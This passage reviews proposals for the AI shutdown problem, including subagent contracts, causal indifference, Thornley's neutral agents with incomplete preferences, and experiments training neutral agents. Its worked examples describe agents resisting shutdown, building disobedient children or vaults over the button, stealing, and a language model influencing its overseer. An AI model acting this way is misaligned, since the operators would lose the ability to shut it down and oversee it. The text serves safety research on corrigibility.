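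The new subagent could also bring back an incentive to influence the button, a possibility that Wentworth left open. Suppose the accurate subagent pays the task subagent 1 for a ticket that pays 10 after a press. The task subagent will sell because it considers a press impossible. If the true probability of a press is 0.3, the buyer expects a profit of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Forcing a press would raise this to 9, so the buyer would pay the others up to 7 to agree to an action that forces one. They would accept any payment that more than covered their costs, because they think the action can't affect the button.

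A designer would therefore have to stop the accurate subagent from paying for actions. Giving it no initial interest in them isn't enough, because its bets create one. The patch also leaves the vault in place, since a subagent that cares only about its winnings has no reason to protect the operators' access. Wentworth offered the idea as the first thing he would try, without a proof or an experiment.

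### Allowing bets on the button and no others

The tickets lose money because their payoffs depend on the operators' decision as well as the button. A bet on the button alone is safer. Suppose such a bet adds *a* to both subagents' utilities if the button is unpressed and *b* if it is pressed. The task subagent gains only if *a* is positive, and the shutdown subagent gains only if *b* is positive. If both want the bet, it pays whether or not the button is pressed, so an outsider who offered it would always lose.

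This argument holds only if the subagents are fully certain about whether the button will be pressed. If one assigns a probability of 0.1 to a press and the other assigns 0.9, both would accept a bet that pays 1 if the button is unpressed and loses 0.1 if it is pressed. They would still never agree to a bet that loses whether or not the button is pressed.

A designer could let the subagents trade control according to the button's position and forbid all other bets. This would allow the contract but rule out the tickets, so the agent could not acquire a stake in the operators' decision by holding one.

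Bets can be hard to recognise. If the agent orders parts that it will need only if the operators extend a project, the value of the order depends on a decision that may be connected with the button. Forbidding every such plan would make the agent much less useful. Allowing some of them requires an accurate account of what is connected with the button, and the subagents set that information aside when they plan. The rule also does not prevent bad agreements that involve no bet, such as building the vault or switching off the sensor when no subagent expects a press.

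### Giving every subagent the same assumption

If all the subagents made the same assumption about the button, opposite beliefs could no longer lead them to agree. But they would no longer agree to the contract either, because no shared probability of a press makes both subagents prefer it to the compromise. If both assumed do(button = unpressed), for example, the shutdown subagent would veto the contract because it would expect less from the contract than from the default.

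They would still buy the losing tickets, however, because they don't need different beliefs to agree on that. The change therefore removes the agreement that the designers wanted and leaves an unwanted one in place.

### One agent with a minimum for each goal

A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* asked why the design needed subagents. A single agent could follow the rule that its actions must beat the default under every expected utility. There would then be no subagents that could threaten to block everything to get a larger share.

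With the original counterfactual beliefs, the contract and the compromise both pass this test. "Always continue" fails because it is worth 0 on u2, while the default is worth 2. The agent still needs a way to choose among the plans that pass, which the reader didn't specify. If it maximised u1, it would choose a plan worth 10.1 on u1 and 3 on u2 over the contract, which is worth 10 on each, and so give up most of the orderly shutdown for a tiny gain. Maximising u1 + u2 would avoid this. The minimum on u2 would rule out the disobedient child that Taylor's agent would build, which is worth 30 on u1 and 0 on u2, but it would still allow a child worth 30 and 2.1.

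The proposal changes how the agent reaches its decisions, but it still needs the false beliefs that cause the errors. If the agent instead calculated both expected utilities with the true press probability of 0.3, the contract would be worth 7 on u1 and 3 on u2. A lottery that ignores the button, continuing with probability 0.6 and otherwise compromising, would be worth 8.4 on u1 and 2.4 on u2. This lottery would pass the test, and an agent that maximised u1 would prefer it to the contract. With the false beliefs, the agent still buys the tickets, since they are worth 1 under both expected utilities.

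### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt study the problem without dividing the agent into subagents. In their model, an AI acts, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI acts again. Their running example is a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user asks.

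They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it has three properties:

- **Obedience:** It shuts down whenever the human asks, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** It ensures that the human asks whenever continuing would be worse for them than shutting down, given what they know.
- **Caution:** Shutting it down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

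Without the last property, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties is at least as good for the human as the baseline.

*Causal indifference* is their name for Taylor's approach, in which one agent maximises the sum of the two subagents' expectations. In their version, u2 is 0 if the agent and its children shut down and −k if they don't. A large enough k stops the agent from building the disobedient child. When that child is worth 30 on u1 and an obedient one is worth 10, the agent builds the obedient one if k is above 20. But a large k also makes the agent willing to give up much of its task for a small reduction in the risk of a failed shutdown. With k at 1,000, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth 10, as much as the entire task.

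Carey and Everitt apply the do-operator to the human's request, whereas Wentworth and Lorell apply it to the button. If the request is the operators' decision to press, an agent that plans for that decision has a reason to keep the button within their reach, so it won't build the vault. It also refuses the tickets, because it expects to lose money whatever the operators decide. The original subagents could avoid these bad agreements in the same way, by making assumptions about the decision instead of the button.

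The agent would then make the same error about whatever leads the operators to make the request, such as a warning light. It would treat the light as unrelated to the request, so an outsider could sell it tickets that depend on the light, and it could lose money on every pair, as before.

More seriously, Carey and Everitt point out that the agent has no incentive to inform the people who make the decision. Their proof that causal indifference can produce a shutdown instructable agent assumes that the agent's best plans happen to leave the human vigilant. They also describe an algorithm that pursues the task with the three properties as constraints. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and engineers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it instead. The case for these methods rests on theorems and small worked examples, not experiments with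 trained agents.

### Preferences that ignore when shutdown comes

Thornley uses neither subagents nor u2. He proposes training an agent to have preferences only between "trajectories" (possible lives of the agent) of the same length, measured by the time until shutdown. For example, the agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer if it shuts down on Tuesday either way. But it has no preference between any life that ends on Tuesday and any life that ends on Wednesday, and it chooses between them at random.

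This is different from valuing them equally. Thornley gives the example of a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the customer may still have no preference between it and the pistachio. Such *incomplete* preferences avoid the fragile balance of a built-in switch, because raising the value of a later shutdown from 10 to 12 doesn't make the agent prefer to shut down later.

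Real agents rarely choose exactly when they will shut down. They choose between actions that make some times more likely than others. In one of Thornley's examples, a paperclip-making agent can allow shutdown or use up some resources to resist it:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

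An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because it would expect 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better in both columns.

The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't accept a loss to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer who has no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel has no reason to bribe the shop to bias it. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*. A neutral agent won't resist shutdown if resisting would leave it worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none.

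Some choices are better for one length and worse for another. Thornley describes an action that earns $1 immediately and an investment that earns $3 one step later. Under some further conditions, the agent compares such choices by adding up its expected utilities for the different lengths, on scales that its trainers set. If the scales are equal, the immediate action is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. A subagent that assumed an early shutdown could have vetoed the investment.

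The sum resembles Taylor's formula with one term for each button history. The scales play the role of probabilities, but the agent's actions can't change them. The agent's actual beliefs about shutdown can be accurate because it doesn't use them to weight the terms. This avoids Thornley's worry that a false belief about shutdown would distort an agent's other beliefs, for example by making it invent new laws of physics under which shutdown is impossible.

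*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it receives together with the human's shutdown command. Each act combines an ordinary option with a decision about shutdown, and preferences over ordinary options and preferences over shutdown decisions must not depend on each other.

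Neutrality can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of reaching that step if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. The user's expected balance is about $100 from work and $3 from theft, but theft yields $1 more whether or not the agent reaches the next step, so the neutral agent steals. The task subagent would also steal, since it assumes that theft can't lead anyone to press the button. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss.

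A neutral agent could also block its button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it because the site is convenient. Thornley recommends providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

### Observing shutdown or setting it

The neutral agent refuses the losing tickets because it knows that together they lose money whether or not the operators press the button. It has this advantage over the button subagents because it uses ordinary conditioning, which preserves the link between the operators and the button.

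For the same reason, it can gain from what Soares and colleagues called "managing the news". In an example that Thornley adapted from theirs, an agent earns $2 and then learns whether its next job is worth $0 or $3, with equal chances. If the job is worth $0, the agent will complete it and then shut down. If the job is worth $3, people will probably shut the agent down before it finishes, so it has only a 0.2 chance of completing the job. Before learning which job it has, the agent can build a robot that raises this chance to 0.8 by resisting shutdown.

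If the agent shuts down before the job, it has $2 whether or not it builds the robot. If it completes the job, it earns an average of $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because the robot raises the share of surviving cases that have the valuable job. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot.

Thornley expects this to cause few problems in practice. The agent has to commit to resistance in advance, because once it knows what the job is worth, it no longer wants to spend resources on resisting. Making such a commitment also takes resources, and the agent won't want to make one that takes too many. This argument depends on how many resources commitments are likely to take, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that can make them using few.

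The do-operator would remove the reason to build the robot, but would also make the agent misjudge bets on what the operators will do. The table compares four designs. Those that use the do-operator apply it to the button.

| Design | Buys the losing tickets? | Manages the news? | Reason to make its children obey the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subagents | Yes | No | The shutdown subagent's veto |
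| Causal indifference | Yes | No | The penalty in u2 |
| Utility indifference | No | Yes | None |
| Neutral agent | No | Yes | Copying itself is easier than building a different agent |

The last entry is weaker than a veto. Thornley argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, while training a different kind of child agent would take a lot of resources and people could notice it. But if someone else had already built a capable agent that resisted shutdown, hiring it might take very few resources.

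### Experiments with neutral agents

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be neutral by lowering their reward if they chose one length of life too often. Each agent moves through a small maze collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. It repeats the same maze 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. If it has chosen the longer life in six of eight attempts, the reward for choosing it again is 0.81 times the normal amount, and the reward for choosing the shorter life is about 1.23 times. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

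The researchers trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 unseen mazes. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations and tested it on 1,000 others. "Usefulness" is the share of available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chooses. "Neutrality" is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally often.

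| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The maze agents became more useful as well as more neutral. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training mazes.

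Another test came closer to the shutdown problem. In 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but reduced oversight. The alternative kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for each length. The model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time when trained with the ordinary reward and 47% of the time when trained with the new one. A fully neutral agent would never have chosen that option, and a model that had merely learned to pick between two options at random would choose it about half the time. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agents remain neutral when actions only change the probabilities of different lengths, and Thornley's argument depends on that case.

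*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the usefulness score hides what a neutral agent loses. In its example, an agent has two steps to collect coins in a maze, or five if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent does this only half the time, yet both agents get a perfect score because each does as well as possible for the length it chooses. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the designer adds coins that an agent can reach only by pressing the button.

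Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley expects neutral agents to do better outside such mazes, where they can't simply choose how long to run, because they would still work and invest like someone who can't affect their time of death. But even there, a neutral agent won't pay to keep running, so it wouldn't spend $1 to ask for another day of work that would earn its user $100.
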